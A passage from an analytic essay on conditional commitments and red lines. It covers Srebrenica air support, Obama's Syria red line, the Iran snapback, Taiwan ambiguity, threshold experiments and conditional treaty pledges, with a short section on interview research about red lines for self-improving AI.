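A more serious possibility is that the important decision had already been made outside the approval chain. DutchNews (2015) reported a documentary's claim that the United States, France and Britain had agreed in May to halt air strikes and had not told the Dutch. If so, the peacekeepers were requesting something their allies had privately ruled out. Any such agreement cannot have covered all air support, since NATO did bomb on 11 July. Records of the leaders' telephone calls were still classified in 2015. An agreement would help explain why so many officials along the chain were reluctant.

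The reluctance to use air power continued after Srebrenica fell. Serb forces turned next to the safe area of Žepa, which had one battalion of Ukrainian peacekeepers. According to the United Nations, Janvier told his subordinate in Sarajevo on 14 July that close air support could not be considered at Žepa. Žepa fell later that month.

The procedure changed after ministers and generals from the main troop-contributing countries met in London on 21 July. They announced that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a substantial and decisive response, and by 1 August NATO had extended the threat to the remaining safe areas. The Secretary-General gave the UN's key for air strikes to Janvier, so two military commanders could approve strikes without asking a civilian. On 28 August a mortar shell killed about forty people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so the British general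 Rupert Smith held the key, and he approved air strikes. NATO began bombing on 30 August and continued, with a pause in early September, for about two weeks until the Serbs agreed to pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo.

It is tempting to conclude that simpler approval produced action. But there were still two keys, one for the UN and one for NATO. What had changed was who held the UN's key and how willing that person was to use it. Several other things had changed as well:

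- The last British troops had left Goražde just before the bombing, so the Serbs had far fewer peacekeepers to seize.
- A new rapid reaction force had placed artillery on a mountain overlooking Sarajevo.
- Croatia had retaken most of its Serb-held territory in early August, and Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced in western Bosnia during September.
- American negotiators were offering a settlement, so the bombing had a political purpose.

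Smith stressed the last of these, saying at the 2015 meeting that soldiers and politicians had not worked together "until the very end", in August 1995. Annan described in his report how the international community found "a new will" after Srebrenica. The ground offensives probably contributed at least as much as the air campaign to the peace agreement that autumn, but their effects are hard to separate because the two overlapped. The shorter chain of approval made a quick response possible once the governments wanted one.

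### Syria's red line

When a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, President Obama said that moving or using a large quantity of them would be a red line for the United States, and added, "That would change my calculus." He did not mention anyone else's approval or say what he would do. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. It responded by promising more military aid to the rebels.

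On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, although British and French estimates were much lower. Syria blamed the rebels, but the United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and prepared to attack it. The Security Council would not authorise an attack because Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto.

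David Cameron, the British prime minister, recalled the House of Commons for 29 August. His motion accepted only that force might be necessary, and he promised to wait for a report from UN inspectors and hold a second vote before Britain took part. MPs first rejected, by 332 votes to 220, an opposition text that left force open on stricter terms. Later that evening they rejected Cameron's motion by 285 to 272. Most MPs had voted for one text or the other, but neither passed because the two parties could not agree on the conditions. Cameron said at once that he would respect the result, and Britain dropped out.

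American warships were already in position when Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided to strike Syria. He said he believed he had the authority to do so but would ask Congress anyway. A Senate committee approved a limited operation by 10 votes to 7 on 4 September, but support in the House of Representatives looked too weak to pass it. On 9 September a journalist asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said it could hand over all its chemical weapons within a week, but that it was not going to. Within hours, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov proposed something similar, and Syria welcomed the idea. Obama then asked Congress to postpone its vote, and neither full chamber ever voted.

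The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

### Did the threat to Syria fail?

The warning did not deter the Ghouta attack, which came a year later. Approval conditions are not an obvious cause, since nobody had announced any before the attack. The Syrian government may have learned more from the mild American reaction to the smaller attacks that spring. People disagree about what happened after the Ghouta attack.

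Critics say that Obama drew a red line, backed down, and was rescued by Russia. Allies that had been ready to act, especially France, had to wait for a vote they had not expected. Syria also kept some chemical weapons capacity. International inspectors could never confirm that Syria's declaration of its stockpile was complete. Syrian forces later used chlorine, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people at Khan Shaykhun.

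Obama's defenders answer that the threat produced the agreement. Syria had refused for decades to join the treaty, and it agreed to join while American ships were within range. The planned strikes would not have destroyed the stockpile, since bombing nerve agent risks spreading it. Obama later said he was proud of the decision to hold back.

The two sides are partly judging different threats. After Ghouta, the United States was trying to get something in return for not retaliating, which is compellence, rather than to prevent a chemical attack. A threat too weak for one purpose can be strong enough for the other. Suppose strikes would have done the Syrian government 6 units of harm, and giving up its declared weapons 1 unit. Giving them up would be worthwhile if the government thought the chance of strikes was above one in six. A chance that high was believable even with Congress likely to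 refuse, because Obama had said that he didn't need its permission. The agreement also benefited the Syrian government, since the United States now needed it to stay in place and cooperate. Without records from Damascus and Moscow, nobody can say how much of the result was due to fear of an attack. But it seems too harsh to call the threat worthless when Syria gave up most of its stockpile while facing it.

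Later events also weaken the argument that Obama should simply have struck. Three days after the chemical attack at Khan Shaykhun, President Trump fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase without asking Congress. A year later, after another chemical attack, at Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck without a vote. Acting without approval made the response fast, but the 2017 strike didn't reliably deter further attacks.

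### Would better rules have helped?

The 1867 guarantee of Luxembourg was faulty in its wording, and newspapers reported the fault. A power planning to march through the country therefore did not need to test the guarantors' resolve. Germany may not have thought much about the guarantee in 1914, as Luxembourg had almost no army and lay on its route to France. In Bosnia and Syria, the challengers tested the response by going a little further each time. The Serbs took an observation post before they took the town, and Syria's forces used small amounts of sarin before Ghouta. A slow or undecided response to a small violation gave them useful information for planning a larger one.

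The remedies differ too. Luxembourg needed a rule that left the attacker out. Britain's 1870 treaties about Belgium showed that such a rule was easy to write, but someone still had to be willing to fight for Luxembourg. At Srebrenica, the confusion of 11 July might have been avoided if a single commander had had authority to call in aircraft, or if requests had gone ahead by default unless someone refused them in time. Neither change would have helped on 6 or 8 July unless the person deciding had been more willing to act, and less worried about hostages, than the officials who refused.

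In Syria's case, the obvious remedy was for Obama to ask Congress for approval in 2012, before or soon after he announced his red line. Asking early would have risked a public refusal, but he could have limited the damage by waiting to draw the line until he knew who would support him.

As with alliances, failed commitments are easier to find than untested ones, so these cases cannot show how often such commitments fail.

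## How should the conditions be defined, and what does ambiguity do?

Rupert Smith could approve the bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in August 1995 because the UN's key passed to him when Janvier was away. A usable approval condition settles that sort of question before a crisis. It has to answer seven of them:

- Who decides? Dulles spoke of Congress's terms in 1954, but he had heard them from eight leaders at a meeting, and no chamber ever voted.
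- On what evidence? Cameron told MPs in 2013 that Britain would wait for the UN inspectors, whose job was to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, not who.
- By what vote? A majority of those present and a majority of all members can give opposite results when many are away.
- By what date? Consent that arrives after the neighbour has fallen does it no good.
- What does silence mean? At Srebrenica an unanswered request for aircraft amounted to a refusal.
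- Who can stand in for an approver who is absent?
- When does the commitment lapse? The French treated the American offer of 1954 as open until Dulles complained that it could not be.

Leaving one question unanswered can undermine careful answers to the others. For example, a rule that gives a legislature seven days to vote is of little use if nobody knows what happens when the legislature misses the deadline.

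### Rewriting "reasonable assurance"

In *The Uses of Military Power*, US defense secretary Weinberger (1984) proposed six tests for sending troops into combat abroad. He did so in November 1984, a year after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks in Beirut. The fifth test, the only one that depended on other people's consent, was "some reasonable assurance" of support from the American people and Congress. The others were a vital interest, a firm intention to win, clear objectives, constant reassessment and the use of force only as a last resort.

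The phrase leaves all seven questions open. Depending on whether they want to fight, presidents can cite a friendly conversation with a few senators as assurance or a hostile newspaper as evidence that it is lacking. When some critics took the test literally, Weinberger replied that it did not mean "we have to take a poll before we act" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

Suppose the United States had promised to defend the eastern neighbour in our example. A checkable version of the test might read:

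> If the secretary of defense certifies that a foreign army has entered the neighbour's territory, and gives Congress the evidence, each chamber will vote within seven days on a resolution to defend the neighbour. The president will send forces if a majority of those voting in each chamber approve. A chamber that has not voted within seven days counts as having approved, and that approval lasts thirty days. If a chamber cannot meet, its two party leaders may jointly give a thirty-day approval in its place. This commitment lapses after two years unless Congress renews it.

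On the eighth day, anyone following the news could tell whether the condition had been met. The clause still has a weakness, because a reluctant administration could decline to certify the invasion. Congress would also have to pass the rules beforehand, and people would argue about whether silence or a decision by two party leaders can lawfully replace a vote on war.

The rewritten clause includes the American people only through their representatives. A condition about public opinion could name a polling firm, a question and a percentage, but poll answers depend heavily on what people have just heard, as the experiment by Levy and colleagues showed.

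The president would give up much flexibility. Members of Congress often prefer to encourage a war without voting for it, as Hulme found. Some of them would vote no, so the strict clause could block an intervention that Weinberger's test would have allowed. The public may also support the intervention only after troops are in action. Surprise becomes almost impossible, since the challenger can follow the debate. A president with doubts can no longer stay out quietly by citing a lack of support, because if both chambers vote yes, he has to fight or break his word.

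Weinberger wanted lasting support, and a vote in Congress in the first week cannot show what members will think after a year of casualties. Congress could vote again every six months, but then the enemy would know how long it had to hold out.

Weinberger meant his test as a caution to presidents, and loose wording may be better for that purpose, but it is less suitable for a threat. Secretary of State George Shultz publicly objected to the tests because he worried that diplomacy would suffer without credible threats of force. Weinberger insisted that nobody should take them as a sign of unwillingness to fight, but a challenger reading the fifth test could not have told how much support would be enough.

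### Default rules and the Iran snapback

The default rule in the rewritten clause lets the president act if Congress does nothing. The UN Security Council adopted a more ambitious default in 2015. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. But new sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, and Russia or China was likely to veto them.

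Resolution 2231 solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. After a complaint, members would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If that proposal failed for any reason, the old sanctions would return. A Russian veto could therefore only bring the sanctions back, and the United States, Britain and France could each ensure their return by vetoing the proposal. The table sets out the procedure, using the text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

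| Question | Answer in Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Any state in the agreement can start the process, and the Council then votes |
| On what evidence? | The complaining state must believe that there has been "significant non-performance" |
| By what vote? | Nine votes and no veto, to keep the sanctions lifted |
| By what date? | Within 30 days of the complaint |
| What does silence mean? | The sanctions return after the thirtieth day |
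| Who can stand in? | If no member proposes a draft within 10 days, the Council's president must |
| When does it lapse? | Ten years after the agreement's adoption day, unless the sanctions have already returned |

Russia and China voted for this in 2015, so in effect they gave up their vetoes on the return of sanctions before they knew what the dispute would be about. The complaining state could also stop the process by reporting within 30 days that the problem had been solved, which gave it something to bargain with.

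France, Germany and Britain made their complaint on 28 August 2025. The ten years were due to end on 18 October, after which the three countries could no longer have used the procedure. They offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but no deal followed. South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, so it had to propose keeping the sanctions lifted, but it abstained on its own draft.

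The proposal to continue sanctions relief for Iran got four votes on 19 September, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members voted against it, and Guyana was among those that abstained. Because the proposal needed nine votes in favour, an abstention counted towards restoring sanctions. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same numbers. The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September.

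Governments disagreed about whether the sanctions on Iran had returned. At the first vote, Russia denied that there were legal, political or procedural grounds for using the procedure and called the three European states "chronic violators" of the agreement. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's complaint, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. After the second vote, the Russian delegate said "there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Britain said that every member state had to apply them. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records both positions.

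Britain's reading fits the text better. The resolution requires a participant to believe there has been a serious failure, and it only "encourages" the parties to try the agreement's own dispute procedures first. But the drafters did not say whether a state that has itself broken the agreement can still complain, or who decides if a complaint is valid. The second gap had already caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the agreement and most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. So a condition may need an eighth answer, naming someone to settle disputes over whether the other seven have been satisfied.

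The default rule prevented a veto, but it couldn't make anyone enforce the resulting sanctions, and a government that denies the sanctions exist is unlikely to inspect cargo for violations.

The rule also failed to keep Iran to the agreement. France said that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, while China blamed the American withdrawal in 2018. The Europeans waited until 2025 to bring back the sanctions. They had reason to hesitate, because Iran had announced in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying altogether. A Russian veto was unlikely to save Iran from sanctions, but Iran could reasonably doubt that the Europeans would act.

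### Doubt about the line and doubt about approval

A challenger may be unsure whether a particular move would count as the trigger event, or whether the approvers would agree to a response if it did. The distinction matters because vagueness about the trigger event can sometimes strengthen a threat.

Suppose the challenger values the whole neighbour at 4 and its border province at 1, and would lose 6 in a war. If the government has promised to respond only when an army crosses a river beyond the province, the challenger can take the province safely. If the promise instead covers "serious aggression", the challenger might see a 20% chance that taking the province would count. With an 80% chance that a response is approved, the risk of war is 16%. That is just enough to deter the challenger, because a prize worth 1 is not worth taking when the risk of war is above one in seven, or about 14%.

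If the chance of approval is only 50%, the commitment still deters a full invasion, which clearly counts as serious aggression. But the risk of war over the province falls to 10%, so the challenger takes it. Vague wording protected the province only while approval was fairly certain. In practice, vague wording may also make approval less certain, since a legislator who does not want to fight can argue that seizing one province isn't serious aggression.

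The committer can remove doubt about the trigger by drafting more carefully. Doubt about approval is harder, because only the approvers can remove it, by voting early or saying how they would vote.

The political scientist Dan Altman thinks that challengers spend much of a crisis looking for moves like taking the province. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest over gaps in red lines, whereas most scholars had described it as a contest in which each side tries to show that it is willing to fight. In such a move, which diplomats call a fait accompli, the challenger takes something before anyone responds, without crossing a red line. The defender must then accept the loss or start the fighting itself.

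A red line can be imprecise, like "serious aggression" or a border that two countries draw differently. It can be incomplete, forbidding one way to reach a goal but leaving another open. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, which Altman studied, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers then flew supplies over the blockade, leaving the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot. A line can also be unverifiable, so that the challenger can cross it and deny it, as Syria did when it blamed the rebels for the attack on Ghouta.

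Altman also collected every land grab by fait accompli since 1918. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening someone into giving it up. Two-thirds of the land grabs were aimed at a geographical gray area, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries, even though most of the world's land is not in dispute. But states dispute places partly because they want them, so a challenger might have gone after the same islands even if the borders had been clear. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, noted that the cases mostly involve small islands, remote terrain or covert infiltration, and that there is little evidence that rivals of the United States plan to conquer anything large this way.

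Small gains can add up, though. Suppose the challenger divides the neighbour into four provinces worth 1 each and faces a 10% risk of war each time it takes one. Each step is worth taking, and the challenger has a 66% chance of getting all four without a war. The total risk of war is then 34%, less than the 40% needed to deter a single invasion. *Salami Tactics* (2021), which used a model and two cases 200 years apart, found that this approach appeals to a government when retaliation would be costly, the victim is unlikely to win the land back, the seizures are easy, the challenger can calm fears about what it will take next, and there is more to take.

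If the approvers consider each seizure separately, a challenger can more easily take land piece by piece, because no single province seems worth a war. The committer could define the trigger cumulatively, so that the approvers have to vote once the challenger has taken a certain amount of land within five years, even if the last piece was small.

Making a line precise can also put it in the wrong place. Altman and Miller compared red lines for nuclear programmes, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and asked how a government could exploit the weaknesses of each. Outsiders can usually detect a test, but by then the country has a bomb. Building a weapon is closer to the real danger but is easier to hide. Enrichment starts early and inspectors can measure it, but it is a matter of degree, and a country can do a lot of it for power stations.

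### What an uncertain threshold does to partners

The lines discussed so far are ones a government draws to stop an opponent. Sometimes several parties must all stay behind a line, and each has to give something up to do so. Uncertainty about where the line is can then stop them from cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

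The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then privately chose how much to contribute.

In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, and a computerised spinning wheel set it between €10 and €20 after everyone had contributed. In others the wheel set the number of chips needed, between 100 and 200. A fourth set of groups faced both uncertainties. There were ten groups of each kind.

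| What the players knew | Average proposed target | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the threshold and the loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, one player's contribution could decide whether the group reached it. If the other nine had each bought 15 chips, the last player could spend €6 on another 15 and avoid losing €15. An uncertain threshold removed that incentive. Once the group had bought 100 chips, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also paid him 5 cents, so he got back 20 cents for each euro he spent. The ten players together gained €2 from the same chip,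 so they would all have done best if the group had bought 200 in total.

Players with an uncertain threshold promised more than the others but gave only about half of what they promised. Among those who knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, four-fifths gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged. Even so, two of those groups failed because one member in each gave far less than promised, and groups that aim exactly for the threshold have no margin for such a shortfall.

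A little uncertainty about the threshold does less harm. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds exceeded a certain width, and their experiments supported the prediction. With the payoffs of the first experiment, that width would be about 16 chips, because within a narrower range each chip reduces the risk enough to repay its buyer. Other experiments suggest that groups do especially badly when they don't know the odds, and better when some members signal early that they will contribute.

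The players were students who played once for small sums and could exchange only numbers, whereas governments can talk for years, watch each other and punish cheats. The experiment also concerns a threshold set by nature, and negotiators can't make such a threshold certain by agreeing on a figure. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out that countries agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to do it. Fear of disaster will keep parties behind an agreed line only if they believe that crossing it would bring disaster. Otherwise they need another reason, such as a penalty.

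### Is it better to be vague about Taiwan?

The United States had a defence treaty with the government on Taiwan until the end of 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, which replaced it, provides for the supply of defensive weapons but does not promise that the United States will fight, and it leaves the president and Congress to decide on any response to an attack. Officials call this strategic ambiguity. It is partly deliberate, since a president could say what he intends, but he could not remove all of it because he cannot speak for Congress.

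Supporters of American ambiguity about defending Taiwan think that it restrains both sides. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators in April 2021 that China would see a clear American commitment as deeply destabilising, and that it could encourage Taiwan to move towards declaring independence. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asian policy at the White House, also warned that a clear commitment had serious drawbacks. Others, including Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted a clear promise to reduce the chance that China would gamble on the United States not responding.

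Vagueness can also protect places that a government would not fight for. Weinberger warned against declaring in advance that some area lay outside the American defence perimeter, as he said the United States had done with Korea in 1950. Suppose there are ten islands, each worth 4 to a challenger that would lose 6 in a war, and the government would fight for five of them. If it names the five, the challenger takes the others. If it says nothing, the challenger sees a 50% chance of war over each island, which is above its threshold of 40%, and takes none. But if the government would fight for only three, the chance falls to 30% and silence protects none of the islands, while naming the three would protect those. Ambiguity works in this example only when the challenger's average estimate of the chance of war is above 40%.

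This result is awkward for American policy because an estimated chance of intervention that was high enough to deter China in 1980 may be too low now. China's armed forces are much stronger, so China would probably expect to lose less in a war. In the model, if the challenger's loss falls from 6 to 3, the chance of intervention needed to deter it rises from 40% to 57%, so a 50% chance is no longer enough.

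Restraining both sides becomes harder too. In the earlier example, a chance of help between 40% and 62.5% restrained both the challenger and the neighbour. If the challenger's loss falls to 2, its threshold rises to 67%, and no chance of help is both high enough to deter the challenger and low enough to restrain the neighbour. The government would have to give up ambiguity and say that it will help only after an unprovoked attack.

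The history does not settle the argument. China has not invaded, but for much of the period it may not have been able to. President Biden came close to testing a clear promise when he said in October 2021, and again in May and September 2022, that the United States would defend Taiwan. Taiwan did not declare independence and China did not attack. But the White House said after the first statement that its policy had not changed, and Biden said the same the day after the second, so Beijing and Taipei had good reason to think the old policy still stood.

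Some members of Congress have tried to settle only the question of approval. A bill introduced in 2020, and again in 2021, would have authorised the president in advance to use limited force to defend Taiwan. A sponsor of the first version said the authority would lapse after five years. The president could then have stayed vague about his intentions, but China would no longer have had any reason to hope that Congress would stop him. This seems the better kind of ambiguity for a government that likes ambiguity, because it leaves the challenger fewer people to influence. It also gives the president fewer excuses for not intervening, which may be one reason presidents have not pressed for it.

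### AI researchers on red lines

Some researchers and officials have proposed red lines for AI systems that do AI research. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems until people can no longer follow or control the process. One proposed line comes from a meeting of scientists in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This requires approval, but the approver could be anyone from a head of government to an engineer who clicks a button.

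Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited and asked what they thought of red lines. The interviewers described a red line as a limit that should bring "a big response" from developers or governments if anyone crossed it. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

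The researchers were divided over whether this was a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A rule against autonomous self-improvement addresses the right danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. A rule based on a particular test score is easy to check, but a harmless system could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it. Choosing between enrichment and weapon-building as a nuclear red line poses the same difficulty, except that physicists know how enrichment leads to a weapon.

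Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. One researcher at a leading company thought verifying that developers were complying would be "a nightmare". Another said that AI might reach a chosen threshold without being very dangerous, so the rule would block useful work and later look silly. A former researcher at such a company said that a line set too early holds back good research and one set too late is useless. Another former employee compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is partly praise, since nobody can persuade such a supervisor to change its mind.

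Almost all participants favoured measures to make AI development more visible, such as compulsory reporting. It is less clear how many preferred these to red lines. Field and colleagues concluded that researchers had this preference, but only five clearly said so, though often without being asked. The sample was small and not random, ten participants were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and a single author identified the themes. The study is better evidence of which objections experts raise than of how many experts hold them. Opinions may also have changed since 2025.

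The objection to concrete thresholds is strongest when crossing one automatically triggers a major intervention, but a measurable threshold could trigger a review instead. Once a system scored above the threshold on a chosen test, named reviewers would have, say, thirty days to judge whether it was dangerous, and the developer would have to stop if they had not cleared it by then. If the test was badly chosen, a false alarm would cause a month's delay. The test would still miss a dangerous system that scored below the threshold, so the reviewers would also need the power to start a review themselves.

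## When do promises of "I will if you will" lead to joint action?

In most of the cases so far, an approver decided whether somebody else could act. In a joint undertaking, every party is both committer and approver, because each promises to act if the others do. Such a promise protects a party from having to act alone, and that risk may be the only reason it hasn't acted. But the promise may not be enough to bring about joint action, because some parties would rather stay out and let the others act.

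### Wanting to join and wanting to stay out

For example, three countries might fish the same shrinking stock, and each could stop for five years to let it recover. If all three continue, they get 0 each. If all three stop, they get 3 each. If two stop, they get 1 each, and the third gets 4 because it has the recovering stock to itself. If only one stops, it gets −2, and we assume the other two get 2 each.

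| How many of the other two stop | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 4 |

Each country gains by continuing, whatever the others do, so all three continue and get nothing, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that two countries that have stopped fishing would refuse to buy fish from a third that continues, cutting the third country's payoff from 4 to 2. Each country would then want to stop if both of the others did. This is a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The countries could still fail to stop, because each has to be fairly confident that the others will. If a country thinks that each of the others will stop with the same independent probability, it should stop only if that probability is above about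 73%. Reassurance helps here because a country that is sure the other two will stop has no reason to go back on its word, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by fishing.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complained that scholars often play down the temptation to stay out by treating such problems as coordination games. He considered migratory tuna, the ozone layer and the climate closer to prisoner's dilemmas. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which game a government is playing, because a government that intends to stay out can also claim to be only waiting for the others.

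### A pledge that is safe to sign

Each of the three fishing countries could sign a binding pledge to stop fishing that takes effect only if all three sign. Alternatively, the pledge could bind its signers once any two countries have signed. A country that does not sign keeps fishing.

| How many of the other two sign | All three must sign: sign / refuse | Any two are enough: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|
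| Neither | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Both | 3 / 0 | 3 / 4 |

If all three countries must sign for the pledge to take effect, signing is never worse for a country than refusing, and it is better when the other two have signed. The pledge works because it prevents any country from continuing while the other two stop, which removes the payoff of 4 from the table.

If any two signatures are enough, a country can again get 4 by staying out while the other two sign, and it will stay out if it expects them both to sign. Two countries will probably sign and get 1 each, which is still better than nothing. But since every country would like to be the third, they may all put off signing.

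Even the safer pledge does not guarantee that anyone will sign. If two countries refuse, the third's signature changes nothing, so all three might decide not to sign. Signing may also cause a government trouble with its own fishing industry. If that trouble lowers its payoff by 0.3, the government should sign only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that both of the others will.

### The price of unanimity

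When all three countries must sign, one refusal blocks the agreement, even if the reason is unrelated to fishing. If each country has an independent 80% chance of being politically able to sign, all three will sign only 51% of the time, and the average gain is 1.54 per country.

The looser rule can do better than this, even though it gives countries a reason to stay out. If each country signs two-thirds of the time, signing and staying out are equally attractive, and the average gain is 1.78. In this example, unanimity is the better rule only if each country is at least 84% likely to be able to sign.

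Unanimity also gives the last country to sign a strong bargaining position. The other two each gain 3 if it signs, so it can ask for a lot in return.

If the third country refuses, the two willing countries would do better to stop fishing together and get 1 each than to carry on and get 0. A third country that expects them to do this will refuse and collect 4. The pledge must therefore prevent the two from stopping without the third, as well as bind them to stop if all three sign. Barrett observed that governments can renegotiate treaties and often do. He concluded that with three or more countries, there may be no treaty that achieves full cooperation and that all of them would keep to voluntarily.

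### Promises that wait for one another

A small change of wording can make the pledge useless. If each country promises to stop fishing once the other two have stopped, all three can keep fishing forever without breaking their promises. When governments discussed intervening in Indochina in 1954, several were similarly waiting for another to decide.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) examines conditional promises between two players. If each promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both refuse. Some promises cannot be kept at all. Two shops might each advertise an item at $500 and offer to undercut any competitor's price by $50, but no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids these problems by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action.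 The fishing pledge does this too, because it takes effect when the third signature arrives, and nobody has to stop fishing first.

When each side is waiting for the other to commit, they can end the wait by signing at the same time. On 3 September 2016, China and the United States joined the Paris climate agreement together, handing their documents to the UN secretary-general at a ceremony in Hangzhou, so neither had to explain at home why it had gone first.

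A neutral party can also collect the pledges, which take effect only once enough have arrived. The UN secretary-general does this for many treaties. If the holder keeps the pledges secret, a country can sign without revealing its willingness to the others, and the last country needed cannot demand more in return for signing because it does not know that it is the last. All the countries have to trust the holder, though.

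Whether one country should go first depends on which game they are playing. In the coordination game, it can simply stop fishing. The second country can see that if it stops too, the third will want to follow, so all three stop and get 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other two would keep fishing and leave the first with −2, so it should go first only by signing the conditional pledge. If signing itself doesn't lower its payoff, it risks nothing, and the other two can no longer say that they are waiting for someone to begin.

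### What binding promises could achieve

Kalai and colleagues also worked out how much conditional promises could achieve if they were certain to bind. Their main result covers any game in which two players each have a finite number of choices. Conditional commitments can produce any outcome that the players could reach together, including by drawing lots, as long as it gives each of them at least as much as they could secure if the other did everything possible to hurt them. For each such outcome, there is a set of commitments from which neither player can gain by switching to a different one. Each player can always choose to play without committing.

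A divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma illustrates the idea. Each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can safely hire one and settle. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma ordinarily depends on the players meeting repeatedly and fearing retaliation, but here they have to meet only once.

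Drawing lots matters when somebody has to give way, as in a dispute over custody of a child. The players can do it without a referee. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one player chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other submits.

The result extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate. In the fishing example, two countries can hold the third to 0 by continuing to fish. Conditional commitments could therefore bring about any reachable outcome in which nobody gets less than 0. These outcomes include all three stopping, two stopping while the third gets 4, and nobody stopping. The theorem shows that joint action is possible, but the countries still have to choose it. Kalai and colleagues compared the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate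 agent's office full of different contracts. The sale happens only if both sign the same contract, so they need to talk first.

The theorem assumes that the commitments are binding. A court can enforce a contract between a buyer and a seller, but Barrett stressed that no third party can do the same between states. Suppose one fishing country signs and then secretly keeps fishing, and the others resume fishing as soon as they find out. If the payoffs build up evenly over the five years, the country gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than three-quarters of that time. Good monitoring could therefore largely substitute for enforcement by a court, provided that the harm to the fish stock is reversible.

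The parties also have to show one another their commitments, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) treats this requirement as a practical weakness of the approach. A government that publishes its treaties may still not want to publish the exact terms on which it would go to war.

### Conditional promises in experiments

Researchers can make promises binding in a laboratory by having the rules of the game enforce them. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied a game in which each player sends a message offering to pay towards something that benefits everyone if at least k players, counting the sender, do the same. Each player chooses their own k. Some of these messages carry no risk for the sender, like the fishing pledge that needs all three signatures. They proved that if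 players send only risk-free messages and keep switching to better ones, they can settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They also designed a laboratory experiment to test this prediction. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, set up a related comparison between conditional and ordinary contributions.

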